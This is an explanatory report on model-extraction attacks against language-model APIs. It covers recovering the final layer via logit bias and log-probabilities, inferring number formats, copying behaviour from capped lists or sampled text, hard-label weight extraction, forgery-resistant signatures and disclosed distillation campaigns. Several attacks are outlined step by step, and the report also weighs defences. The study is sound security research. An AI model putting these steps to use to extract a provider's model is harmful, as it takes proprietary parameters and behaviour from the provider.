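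The collected outputs also showed that ada and babbage use LayerNorm. Language models usually rescale the hidden state just before the last layer, and LayerNorm, one common method, first subtracts the average of the hidden state's numbers. This removes one dimension from the differences between hidden states, and Carlini and colleagues found that dimension missing from both models' outputs.

### A second team and a different lesson

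Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta at the University of Southern California discovered the same weakness independently and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 full lists of probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's servers did not always give the same answer to the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. So the team left two tokens unbiased in every query and used the gap between them to identify which version of the answer they had received.

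The singular values dropped between 4,600 and 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues nevertheless guessed that the true hidden size was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and because corrupted answers could only have raised the count. They then estimated that the model used about 7 billion weights for each token, as most known models with that hidden size do.

The measurement is good evidence that the hidden state had at most about 4,650 numbers. The evidence that it had exactly 4,096 is weaker, because OpenAI does not always use a power of two. Its babbage-002 model has a hidden size of 1,536. Carlini and colleagues found the size of a neighbouring version and OpenAI confirmed it, but nobody published the figure, so outsiders cannot use it to check the guess.

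The two teams drew different lessons from almost the same mathematics. Carlini and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, treated the result as a security flaw. They saw no immediate practical harm in the layer being recovered, but concentrated on how companies could prevent it. Finlayson and colleagues asked what customers could do with the same information, and suggested that providers might want to leave it available.

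"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" uses the set of logit lists a model can produce as a fingerprint. The paper compares a list from Pythia-70M, a small open model, at one point in its training with versions saved at other points. The list fitted only the version that had produced it. A customer who knows a model's fingerprint can check whether the provider has changed the model. If the logits change but the fingerprint stays the same, the provider has probably altered hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. If the fingerprint changes too, the last layer is different.

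The same test could expose a company that sells access to someone else's open model in breach of the model's licence. However, the company could escape detection by fine-tuning the model slightly, so a mismatch does not prove that the company is innocent.

Finlayson and colleagues also argue that the release does little damage, because knowing the size of the hidden state does not help a competitor build a better model and people could already copy a model's behaviour from its outputs. But their own work makes those outputs easier to collect. Once somebody has recovered the layer up to G, a few logits determine all the rest. In the toy model, if a new prompt gives "yes" a logit of 4 and "no" a logit of 3, the substitute layer implies 2 for "maybe" and −1 for "soon". For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, this cuts the number of queries per full list from about 20,000 to about 800. Full lists are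 useful for distillation, so recovering a small part of a model's parameters can also help someone copy its behaviour.

The disagreement is mostly about whom to protect. A provider that closes the gap also removes one way for customers to check, without its cooperation, whether a model has changed. The provider could offer other evidence, but customers would have to trust that evidence.

### How much of the model leaked

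The recovered layer holds only a small share of a model's weights. In LLaMA 7B, one of the open models tested, the last layer has 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 131 million weights, which is about 2% of the model. The share falls as models grow, to about 0.4% in LLaMA 65B. Even this layer is not fully determined, because the matrix G contains about 17 million unknown numbers for LLaMA 7B.

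The attack reveals nothing directly about the weights in the earlier layers, which turn the prompt into a hidden state. The attacker gets the hidden state, mixed by G, for every prompt they have paid to send. They cannot calculate the mixed state for a new prompt without querying the server again, so they cannot run the model themselves.

Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their method to the next layer. The method relies on the last layer being linear, meaning that it only multiplies and adds, and a single non-linear step breaks it. Researchers had recovered whole networks with earlier methods, but only small networks of a simpler type. Those methods need very precise outputs, and they also need inputs that the attacker can vary by tiny amounts, whereas a language model accepts only whole tokens.

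An attacker may be able to remove the uncertainty about G. Companies often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, which allows only a limited set of values. Most choices of G would produce weights outside that set, so in principle the attacker could search for the one that fits. Carlini and colleagues note that this problem is very hard in general, although particular cases might be easier.

### What OpenAI and Google changed

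On March 3, 2024, OpenAI stopped applying logit bias to the log-probabilities it returned. The bias still affects which token the server picks, but customers can no longer use it to control which tokens appear in the list. In the toy example, a customer who adds 10 to the logit of "soon" almost always gets "soon" as the answer, but the list still contains "yes" and "no". Around the same time, OpenAI raised the number of log-probabilities a customer could request from 5 to 20, as customers noticed in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a discussion on its developer forum.

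Google's change is harder to trace. Carlini and colleagues report that Google, like OpenAI, limited customers' ability to use the two features together, but Google Cloud's release notes up to the end of March 2024 do not mention it. Google had added both features to its Python library on December 11, 2023, the same month the warnings went out, according to the release notes in *pypi google-cloud-aiplatform 1.38.0* (2023). Anthropic did not need to make a change because it had never offered logit bias.

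The change also affected honest customers. One customer in *Logit_bias does not work now* had been boosting a few tokens so that the list would contain only those, but the code stopped working. Customers often need this for classification. Someone sorting headlines, for instance, may want to compare the probabilities the model assigns to "Sports" and "Art", even if neither is among the most likely tokens. When someone in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens* asked for this, another user replied that OpenAI was trying to prevent it so that nobody could steal its models.

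Customers lose more when an API leaves out logit bias altogether. In *We need a logit_bias parameter*, a customer moving from OpenAI to Google's Gemini asked for the setting to ban words and force yes-or-no answers. A reply on behalf of Google promised to pass on the request. No one in the exchange connected the missing feature to the attack.

OpenAI's change also left a slower attack possible. When the temperature is 0, the server always picks the token with the highest logit. The attacker can raise the bias on "soon" until the server returns it instead of "yes", and the bias needed equals the gap between their logits. The attacker finds that bias through a series of higher-or-lower guesses, as with the threshold API and the secret between 0 and 15. By biasing many tokens at once, Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries to 3.7 per logit, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities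 were available. They calculated that no method could use far fewer, because each answer names only one token and so carries few bits.

Finlayson and colleagues consider this a weak defence because the attacker has to pay the high price only once. Once someone recovers the layer up to G and publishes it, everyone else can collect full outputs far more cheaply. OpenAI still offers logit bias on some models, so the slower route may work on those.

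Several other defences were available, each with its own drawback:

- Removing logit bias would have stopped every version of the attack known at the time, but customers would have lost a useful feature. A list of banned words could replace some of what they lost.
- Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered layer less accurate, and it also makes the outputs less useful. The noise would have to stay the same whenever a customer repeats a prompt, or the customer could average it out.
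- A limit on biased queries per prompt would require the server to remember every customer's queries and count them together, since one attacker can use many accounts. Storing all those queries creates a privacy risk.
- Adding fake dimensions to the last layer can mislead an attacker about the model's size. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have hidden states of 1,024 numbers.
- A different design for the last layer could remove the weakness completely, but the company would have to train a new model.

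OpenAI chose one of the less burdensome options for itself and its customers. It has since tightened some restrictions, and users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* report that some of its newer reasoning models return no log-probabilities.

### How two features made a wider escape hatch

Together, the two features let a customer obtain the log-probability of any token they named. The list alone covered only the five most likely tokens, and the bias alone showed only its effect on the text. Neither feature is perfectly safe by itself, because a capped list still reveals something about the last layer and the bias alone allows the slower search.

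Delimited release can express the difference between permitting log-probabilities with logit bias and permitting them only without it. Suppose the policy permits only the five highest log-probabilities that the model gives without any bias. Suppose also that two models are identical except that two rare tokens have swapped rows in the last layer, and that neither token ever reaches the top five. The permitted lists are the same for both models on every prompt, because swapping two logits does not change the sum in the softmax. But a customer who boosts one of the two tokens gets a different log-probability from each model, so the server has released more than the policy allows.

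A policy that said only that each response may contain five log-probabilities would not have stopped the attack, because every response would have complied. The caller could use logit bias to choose which five tokens each response covered, and could therefore collect log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary over many queries.

The most important question in this case is therefore who controls what is released. Before March 2024, customers could use logit bias to control which tokens appeared in the list of log-probabilities, and those who did could learn far more than those who did not. Robust declassification is meant to prevent this. OpenAI's change meets that condition for the list, which the bias no longer affects, but not for the generated text, which the bias still steers.

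OpenAI achieved this by having the server compute log-probabilities from the model's original logits, rather than after adding the bias as it did before. A policy that named the output "log-probabilities" without saying which logits they come from would not distinguish the two versions.

OpenAI had already blocked a similar combination in 2023. Until then, customers could ask the API to repeat their prompt with log-probabilities for every token in it, which would have made the attack even cheaper. OpenAI continued to offer the two options separately. A company that approves features one at a time can miss such combinations, so it needs to check each new setting against every output the setting can change.

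The fix made the attack slower and more expensive but not impossible, so its protection depends on how much an attacker is willing to spend. OpenAI was willing to have the hidden sizes of deprecated models published but kept those of gpt-3.5-turbo secret.

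## Capped log-probabilities: what a list of twenty still shows

In effect, OpenAI's March 2024 change lets the server send only the twenty highest log-probabilities for each token of an answer, computed before any bias is applied. Customers still get numbers they use in their work, and the other 100,000 or so stay on the server.

### Who still returns log-probabilities

OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists a limit of twenty and notes that support varies by model. Some of the newest models return no log-probabilities. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support them at all, according to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers should request log-probabilities only when the model's reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. The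 changelog's November entry for the release of GPT-6.2 does not mention log-probabilities.

A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but it has not been consistent since. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, customers who tested GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off got the log-probability of the chosen token but often a server error when they asked for two or more alternatives. Older models can return more alternatives. OpenAI still lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a customer in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* confirmed that a request for twenty worked with GPT-4.1 nano.

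For other companies, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, compare what the main APIs offered in the spring.

| Models | Log-probabilities per token |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning turned off |
| GPT-5 | none |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | up to 20 |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure | up to 5 (April 2026) |
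| Google's Gemini | up to 20 (April 2026) |
| Anthropic's Claude | none (April 2026) |

Access to log-probabilities can depend as much on the endpoint as on the model. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin got an error when requesting them from Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's OpenAI-compatible endpoint. A reply confirmed that this endpoint did not support them yet.

### What the missing tokens leave open

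In *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask which full probability distributions are consistent with a list of the top K tokens. They measure how far apart these distributions are by total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any group of tokens.

Take the four-token toy model and the prompt that gives "yes", "no", "maybe" and "soon" logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Suppose the API returns only the top two logits. The customer then knows that neither hidden token scores above 1, but not how far below it they are. The two might have almost no probability, or each might be as likely as "no", in which case they hold 0.35 of the probability between them. The possibilities are therefore up to 0.35 apart. In general the distance is

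U = (V − K) e^τ / (Z + (V − K) e^τ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary, τ is the lowest score on the list and Z is the sum of e to the power of each score on the list.

If the API returns true log-probabilities, as OpenAI's does, the customer can also calculate the total probability of the hidden tokens. In the toy case, the returned log-probabilities are −0.440 and −1.440, which correspond to probabilities of 0.644 and 0.237. The hidden tokens must share the remaining 0.119, and only the split between them is unknown.

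The difference is much larger on a real model. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, on maths problems and examined 3,200 prompts. With the top twenty raw scores, U averaged 0.908, but with true log-probabilities the probability left to the hidden tokens averaged only 0.176. The second figure is the relevant one for most commercial APIs, and it makes the cap look like a weaker defence than the first does.

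For raw scores, they also prove a limit on how well anyone could guess the full distribution. They measure the error by KL divergence, which is the average gap between the true and guessed log-probabilities, weighted by the true probabilities. A guesser has to reserve some probability for the hidden tokens without knowing whether their true total is zero or the maximum possible. In the toy case, the best compromise is to reserve 13.6%, and the error could still be 0.146. For the Qwen model with twenty scores, the same calculation gives a lower bound of 0.538, so the best achievable error could be higher.

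A customer who has the base model that the company fine-tuned can narrow the possibilities. If fine-tuning raised no hidden logit by more than 1, U falls from 0.908 to 0.492. But the maths training raised at least one hidden logit by more than 5 at 21% of positions, so this method works only after mild fine-tuning.

All these limits apply to one position in one text. The same weights produce every list, so lists from many prompts might together reveal more than each does alone, and the recovery of the last layer worked this way. The cap makes combining lists much less useful. Each new prompt has its own hidden state, which adds 4,096 unknown numbers for a model like LLaMA 7B. A list of twenty log-probabilities supplies only 19 gaps between logits, so the unknowns grow faster than the linear equations. Before the fix, a customer could use logit bias to collect thousands of gaps for a single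 prompt.

### How twenty numbers reveal a number format

*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows how to infer from a single response how finely the server rounds its logits. Number formats differ in the spacing between the values they can store. Just above 1, neighbouring values are about 0.0000001 apart in FP32, a 32-bit format, and about 0.008 apart in BF16, a 16-bit one. Shorter formats make a model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate, and companies rarely disclose which format they use.

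APIs usually send log-probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which seems to hide the format of the logits. But the softmax subtracts the same constant from every logit, and a customer can look for a constant that undoes this. The toy model's first log-probabilities, −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408, look arbitrary until someone adds 2.408 to each and gets 2, 1 and 0. To test for BF16, the attacker proceeds as follows:

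1. BF16 can represent at most 65,536 values, so the first logit must be one of them. Subtracting the first log-probability from each gives a list of candidates for the constant.
2. The attacker adds each candidate to the other 19 log-probabilities and discards it unless every result is within 0.00001 of a BF16 value.
3. If a candidate survives, BF16 fits.

The attacker tests 8-bit formats first, then finer ones, and concludes that the format is FP32 if none fits. This takes milliseconds. A BF16 number has roughly a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting the coarsest 8-bit format, so for any one candidate, the chance that all twenty numbers fit by luck is about 1 in 10³⁰.

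With 100 prompts per model, every test of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave FP32. The newer OpenAI models appeared to use BF16. All tests of GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini gave that result, as did 98% of tests of GPT-4.1 nano and 97% of tests of GPT-4o.

The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 results, because the method also reports FP32 when something has disturbed the pattern. For example, a server that uses BF16 throughout but rescales its logits in FP32 just before the softmax will look like an FP32 server. The method can also confuse similar formats. When the team rounded an open model's logits to one 8-bit format, the method misidentified it as another 8-bit format 11% of the time. The method needs several log-probabilities from the same step, so it did not work on Cohere's API, which returned only one per generated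 token.

With exact arithmetic, the list would give no evidence about the level of the logits. Once the server has rounded the log-probabilities, only certain constants are possible, so the list gives some evidence. None of this recovers a weight, or even the format in which the company stores the weights. A policy can remove the evidence about the logits by requiring the server to add a little random noise before sending the list.

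### Copying a model from its log-probabilities

The last layer gives logits a simple linear structure, and there is evidence of a similar structure in the behaviour of whole models. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) describes a huge table in which each row is the beginning of a text and each column pairs a continuation with a candidate next token. For example, the cell in the row "Once upon a time" and the column "there was a" plus "king" contains the log-probability of "king" after "Once upon a time there was a", minus the average log-probability across the vocabulary.

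A model has logit rank d if this table has rank at most d for every choice of beginnings and continuations. In that case, d numbers summarise everything about a beginning that affects what may follow. A small last layer doesn't guarantee this, because the earlier layers mix the beginning and the continuation in non-linear ways. For models that come close enough to low rank, Golowich and colleagues prove that an algorithm can build a near-copy in polynomial time. In outline:

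1. The algorithm samples many beginnings from the model and keeps some as a basis, so that it can describe other beginnings as mixtures of them.
2. To continue a new text, it finds a mixture that fits the log-probabilities on a stored set of continuations, then uses the mixture to predict the next token.
3. It checks its predictions on fresh continuations from the real model. If one fails, it adds that continuation to the stored set and starts again.

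A check fails only when the new continuation tests something the stored ones did not. In a table of rank d, this can happen only about d times at each position in the text, so the process must end.

This method copies the model's behaviour but doesn't recover its weights. It produces a program that writes text much as the original does, and that program need not be a neural network. A simplified version of the method copied TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, well enough to produce readable sentences, though at least one made little sense, describing a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

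The theorem has two requirements that a commercial API may not meet. First, the error of a rank-d approximation must shrink like 1 divided by a high power of d. In OLMo2-1b, an open model with about a billion weights, the error shrank like 1/d^0.1, so halving it would take about a thousand times the rank. Second, the algorithm needs the log-probability of every token in the vocabulary after any text it chooses. Sampled text alone is not enough, since even models of rank 2 can encode problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn from samples. A list of twenty log-probabilities gives more information than sampled text but less than the full vocabulary, and the theorem does not cover it.

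Full lists would weaken other protections too. In earlier work, the same three researchers generated a model's response to one prompt by querying it only with unrelated prompts, so a company that returned full lists could not rely on refusing particular requests.

The evidence for capped lists comes from experiments. Nie and colleagues used their maths model as a teacher and trained students that started from the same base model. The base model solved 4.0% of a set of school maths problems, and the teacher solved 44.6%. The team measured how much of that gap each student closed.

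| What the student learned from | Score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, no teacher | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top log-probabilities on the maths questions | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full logits on the maths questions | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 solutions written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96.1% |
| Solutions plus logits | 45.7% | 102.6% |

The cap limited copying in one task, where the student learned hardly more from the capped lists than from ordinary text. On a programming task, though, the capped lists closed 46.3% of the gap, about the same as full logits.

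The test is artificial because the students that learned from lists were trained without any of the teacher's solutions, whereas a commercial API sends the answer along with the list. On both tasks, the answers alone closed nearly the whole gap. Adding logits to the maths solutions raised the score by less than three points. These results come from one very small model and students that shared its starting weights, so a large commercial model might behave differently. Still, they suggest that shortening the list does little to prevent copying.

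### Signatures that identify a model

Some people want log-probabilities to check which model produced an answer. The fingerprint that Finlayson and colleagues described in 2024 allows this check, but anyone who has recovered the last layer can invent logits that pass it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) propose a stricter test in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*.

In most language models, the rescaling just before the last layer gives every hidden state the same length, so they all lie on a sphere. The last layer then stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse with as many dimensions as the hidden state. To test a list of logits, a checker reverses the last layer and measures whether the hidden state has the right length. Suppose the toy model rescaled every hidden state to the length of (1, 1), about 1.41. The logits 3, 2, 1 and −1 come from the hidden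 state (2, 1), so they would pass the older test, but they would fail this one because that state has a length of about 2.24.

The team tried the test on outputs from Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. The model that produced the outputs always fitted them best, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the one saved just before it.

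Every known method of forging an ellipse signature requires an outsider to first work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. Finlayson and colleagues did this for a model with hidden states of 64 numbers. The computation grows with the sixth power of that size, so for 4,096 numbers it would take nearly 70 billion times as long. That makes forgery impractical today, though nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) offers another signature, the order in which a model ranks its tokens. It proves that forging this signature is hard in one formal sense, but leaves open whether someone could fake single outputs under either scheme.

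A customer with twenty log-probabilities can't run the ellipse test, which needs at least as many log-probabilities as there are numbers in the hidden state. The 2025 paper assumes that OpenAI's customers can collect these with logit bias, but a change OpenAI made in March 2024 prevents this. A company could still give a trusted auditor fuller outputs and the ellipse, and the auditor could use the ellipse like a secret key to confirm where an output came from. This would reveal much more than a list of twenty, because the auditor would have the last layer's parameters, but it would reveal it to only one recipient.

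### What customers and auditors use the list for

Log-probabilities are commonly used for classification. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) describes the usual method: add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each possible label, convert the totals into probabilities that sum to 1, and choose the label with the highest probability. With the first toy model and the labels "yes" and "no", this gives 0.73 and 0.27. A capped list is enough if it includes both labels, which is likely when the prompt asks for a one-word answer.

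The same numbers can also measure confidence. A business might accept an answer with a probability of 0.99 and send one with a probability of 0.55 to an employee. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 0.9 are right about nine times in ten. A customer needs the probabilities to check that. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a customer asks whether log-probabilities will return and, if not, how else to score confidence.

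Researchers use log-probabilities to calculate the probability of events too rare to observe in samples. Liu and colleagues study how easily an API can be made to repeat protected passages from its training data, such as private emails or copyrighted text, and express the risk as the expected number of queries an attacker would need. If a passage has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of one half, it will produce the passage about once in a million attempts. An auditor can calculate this rate from 20 log-probabilities, but would need millions of samples to estimate it from generated text.

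Log-probabilities also help customers notice when a provider has changed a model without telling them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* presents a test that requests a single token of output and compares the average log-probability of each listed token over time. Averaging reduces the effect of small random variations between a server's answers. The test is cheap enough to run continuously, and unlike the ellipse test, it doesn't need thousands of log-probabilities from a single step. The precision test could complement it by showing that a provider has switched to a coarser number format.

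The known risks of a capped list are small compared with the value of these uses. The precision test reveals something about how the company runs the model, but none of the methods described here recovers weights from the list alone. A company worried about copying has some reason to withhold the list, since the programming students did learn from capped lists, but they learned far more from the text. Customers of GPT-6 Astra still receive the text, but can no longer use log-probabilities to score the model's confidence or watch for unannounced changes.

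## Text only: what sampled tokens give away

The most restrictive policy that still leaves providers a product to sell is to release only sampled tokens. Most providers already do roughly this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sent a one-token request to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities when asked.

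### Estimating a probability by counting

A customer who receives only text can still estimate a token's probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the token comes back. If the token has probability p, it appears about np times in n samples, give or take √(np(1 − p)). The relative error e is that spread divided by the expected count, which gives

n = (1 − p) / (p e²).

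For p = 0.01 and an error of 10%, n is 9,900. About two-thirds of estimates will be that close, and being 95% sure takes about four times as many samples. A single returned log-probability would give p directly.

| Probability of the token | Samples for 10% error | Samples for 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.665 ("yes" in the toy model) | 50 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 990,000 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 10 million |
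| 0.000001 | 100 million | 10 billion |

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a study of how often models repeat their training data, gives the same figures for a probability of 0.001.

The number of samples required makes the 2024 attack on the last layer impractical for an attacker who can only count sampled tokens. For ada, the attacker would need logits on more than 1,024 prompts. If the rarest token needed has a probability of one in a million, estimating that probability to within 10% on every prompt would take about 100 billion samples in total, and errors of that size would probably still hide the pattern the attacker is looking for.

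Rough estimates need far fewer samples and are good enough for some purposes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tests whether one model derives from another, which mainly requires ranking probabilities correctly. On the open model OLMo-7B, estimates from a single sample per prompt had a correlation of 0.71 with the true values. With 16 samples per prompt, the correlation rose to 0.92.

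### How temperature, cut-offs and bias change the cost

The formula assumes that the server samples from the model's own probabilities. A customer who can raise the temperature needs fewer samples to estimate the probabilities of rare tokens. Suppose "yes" has almost all the probability and "soon" has one in a million. At a temperature of 2, the server halves the gap between their logits, so "soon" comes up about once in a thousand samples. The customer can measure how often it appears and convert that frequency back to the original probability. Estimating the original probability to within 10% then takes about 400,000 samples instead of 100 million, though the reduction is smaller if thousands of other rare tokens also become more likely.

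If the company fixes the temperature, customers lose this shortcut. If it also keeps the temperature secret, they can't determine the scale of the logits, because doubling both the temperature and every number in the last layer leaves the probabilities unchanged. At a fixed temperature of 0, the same prompt always gets the same answer, so repeating it reveals nothing new.

A cut-off such as top_p hides rare tokens completely. In the toy model, setting top_p to 0.9 removes "maybe", but "yes" and "no" keep the same relative probabilities, so counting samples still reveals that their logits differ by 1.

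This protection works only if the company chooses the cut-off. A customer who controls top_p can use it to measure a token's probability. With top_p at 0.66, the toy server returns only "yes", because "yes" alone covers that share of the probability. At 0.67, it returns "no" about a quarter of the time. Twenty samples are nearly always enough to tell these cases apart, and ten rounds of halving the range locate the probability of "yes" to within 0.001. This takes about 200 samples in total, whereas counting would take about 220,000 for the same accuracy.

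Logit bias is even more powerful. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) described a binary search that uses it to measure the gap between two logits, and OpenAI's 2024 change did not block this search. Each query adds one bit of precision, so 16 queries measure the gap to 16 bits, even for a token with a probability of one in a million. A text-only policy therefore has to restrict the settings customers can send as well as the outputs they get back.

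### Recovering weights from labels alone

At a temperature of 0, a language model that gives one-token answers behaves like a classifier that returns a label without a score. Cryptographers call this the hard-label setting and have studied it on small image classifiers.

These classifiers consist of ReLU neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and one neuron that outputs x − 1 when that is positive. The network returns "dog" if y is greater than the neuron's output and "car" if it isn't. On a graph, the border between the labels runs along y = 0 until x reaches 1, then slopes upwards. A customer can trace this border using labels alone, and the bend shows exactly where the neuron switches on. But the border doesn't reveal the exact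 weights, because a neuron that outputs 2x − 2 when that is positive, followed by a weight of one half, would produce the same labels.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, extend this idea to networks with several layers:

1. The attacker takes two inputs with different labels and searches between them for a point on the border.
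2. The attacker follows the border until it bends, which means that some neuron has just switched on or off.
3. The attacker measures the border's direction on each side of the bend. Two bends from the same neuron usually determine its weights, apart from a common multiplier that may be negative.
4. To find the sign of the multiplier, the attacker walks away from the bend in both directions. The next bend tends to come sooner on the side where the neuron is on, so a vote over many bends settles the question.
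5. Once the attacker knows one layer, they can calculate its outputs and repeat the process on the next.

Previous label-only attacks had handled at most four neurons. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues tested theirs on an image classifier with 832 neurons and 935,370 weights, and recovered the weights with high precision. But they tested the steps separately and used information an outsider would not have. They assumed perfect knowledge of all earlier layers and calculated the border's direction from the network's own weights. They also left out the time needed to identify which bends belong to the same neuron, which they expected to take weeks.

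Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found another difficulty: in deeper trained networks, some neurons stay on for so many inputs that an attacker may need exponentially many queries to see them switch off. Their attack instead recovers the combined effect of these neurons from bends in the next layer. The resulting copy gives the same outputs as the original as long as those neurons stay on.

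*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), by the same team, carries out the whole attack from labels alone. The targets were networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The attack took about 5 billion queries for four layers and 106 billion for six. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random noise rather than pictures. Each network has about 14,000 weights, so the six-layer attack used around 7.5 million queries per weight.

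Those figures are for one method, and a better method could need far fewer queries. The only firm lower limit comes from counting bits. Each query returns one of ten labels, which carries at most 3.3 bits, so no attack could determine 14,000 arbitrary 32-bit weights with fewer than about 136,000 queries. The six-layer attack used nearly 800,000 times as many, and the best possible attack could need any number in between. Researchers are still making large improvements. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) makes one step, matching bends to neurons, several orders of magnitude faster.

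### How far this is from a production model

All these attacks require the attacker to know the number and size of the layers. They also require a network that computes with high precision and accepts any list of numbers as input. API customers can send only whole tokens, and they usually know little about the model's design. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) aims to remove the need to know the architecture.

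Language models also have a different structure. Nearly all are transformers, which alternate feed-forward blocks with attention, a mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the current one. The feed-forward blocks generally use smooth functions, which have no sharp bends to find.

Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, reconstructed individual blocks from the open models Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The typical error was below 1% at high precision. It stayed below 5% at the lower precisions used in practice, but no reconstruction there matched every stored weight. Shi and Fu fed numbers directly into each block and read its outputs, which no ordinary API allows. They say that working out a block's responses from the model's final outputs "remains unsolved".

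*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) required the same kind of access to small image-recognition transformers. It used 8,193 queries to a block to recover the directions of most of the block's first-layer weights, but not their sizes.

Attention is easier to recover in its simplest form, a single head. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can recover one exactly, using a number of queries that grows with the square of its width. If the input contains only one item, all the attention goes to it, and the output reveals some of the weights directly. With two items, the split of attention between them gives an equation for the remaining weights. A version of the method recovers the head approximately from yes-or-no labels.

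Real models use many heads in parallel, and Bhattamishra and colleagues show that different sets of weights can then give identical outputs. This does little to protect the company, because any of those sets would run the model equally well.

None of these methods recovers the weights of a production language model from its text. Several unsolved problems prevent this, but no one has proved them unsolvable.

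### Why copying needs so few samples

Distillation avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require an accurate estimate of the teacher's probabilities for any particular prompt. The student is trained to predict each token of the teacher's answers from the text before it. Training adjusts the student's weights to lower its average loss, where the loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave it.

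Suppose the toy model is the teacher, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A student that gives the same three tokens 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.90 over many answers sampled from the teacher. The lowest possible average loss, 0.83, comes when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Training on sampled text therefore moves the student towards the same target as training on the full list of probabilities, but with more noise. Because the student uses one set of weights for every prompt, it can apply what it learns from one answer to other prompts, so one answer per prompt may be enough. In the maths experiment by Nie and colleagues, training on 2,000 written solutions closed 96% of the gap between the student and its teacher.

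Theory supports copying a model from its sampled text only when the model is simple. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) considers a learner who, like an API customer, chooses the start of a text and receives a sampled continuation. It gives an algorithm that can learn any model whose table of continuation probabilities has low rank. The learner can then generate text without further queries. One such model is the hidden Markov model, an older kind of text generator that Golowich and colleagues consider too simple to produce meaningful language.

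A copier can use the teacher for more than example answers. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI developers, describes asking a strong model to grade other models' work and explain its criteria. Another method is to train a separate program to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, then train the student to produce answers that the program mistakes for the teacher's. The Forum notes that all these techniques have legitimate uses, which makes abuse hard to detect.

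### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, came from three separate campaigns.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
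| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | reasoning as an agent, use of tools, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding as an agent, use and coordination of tools |

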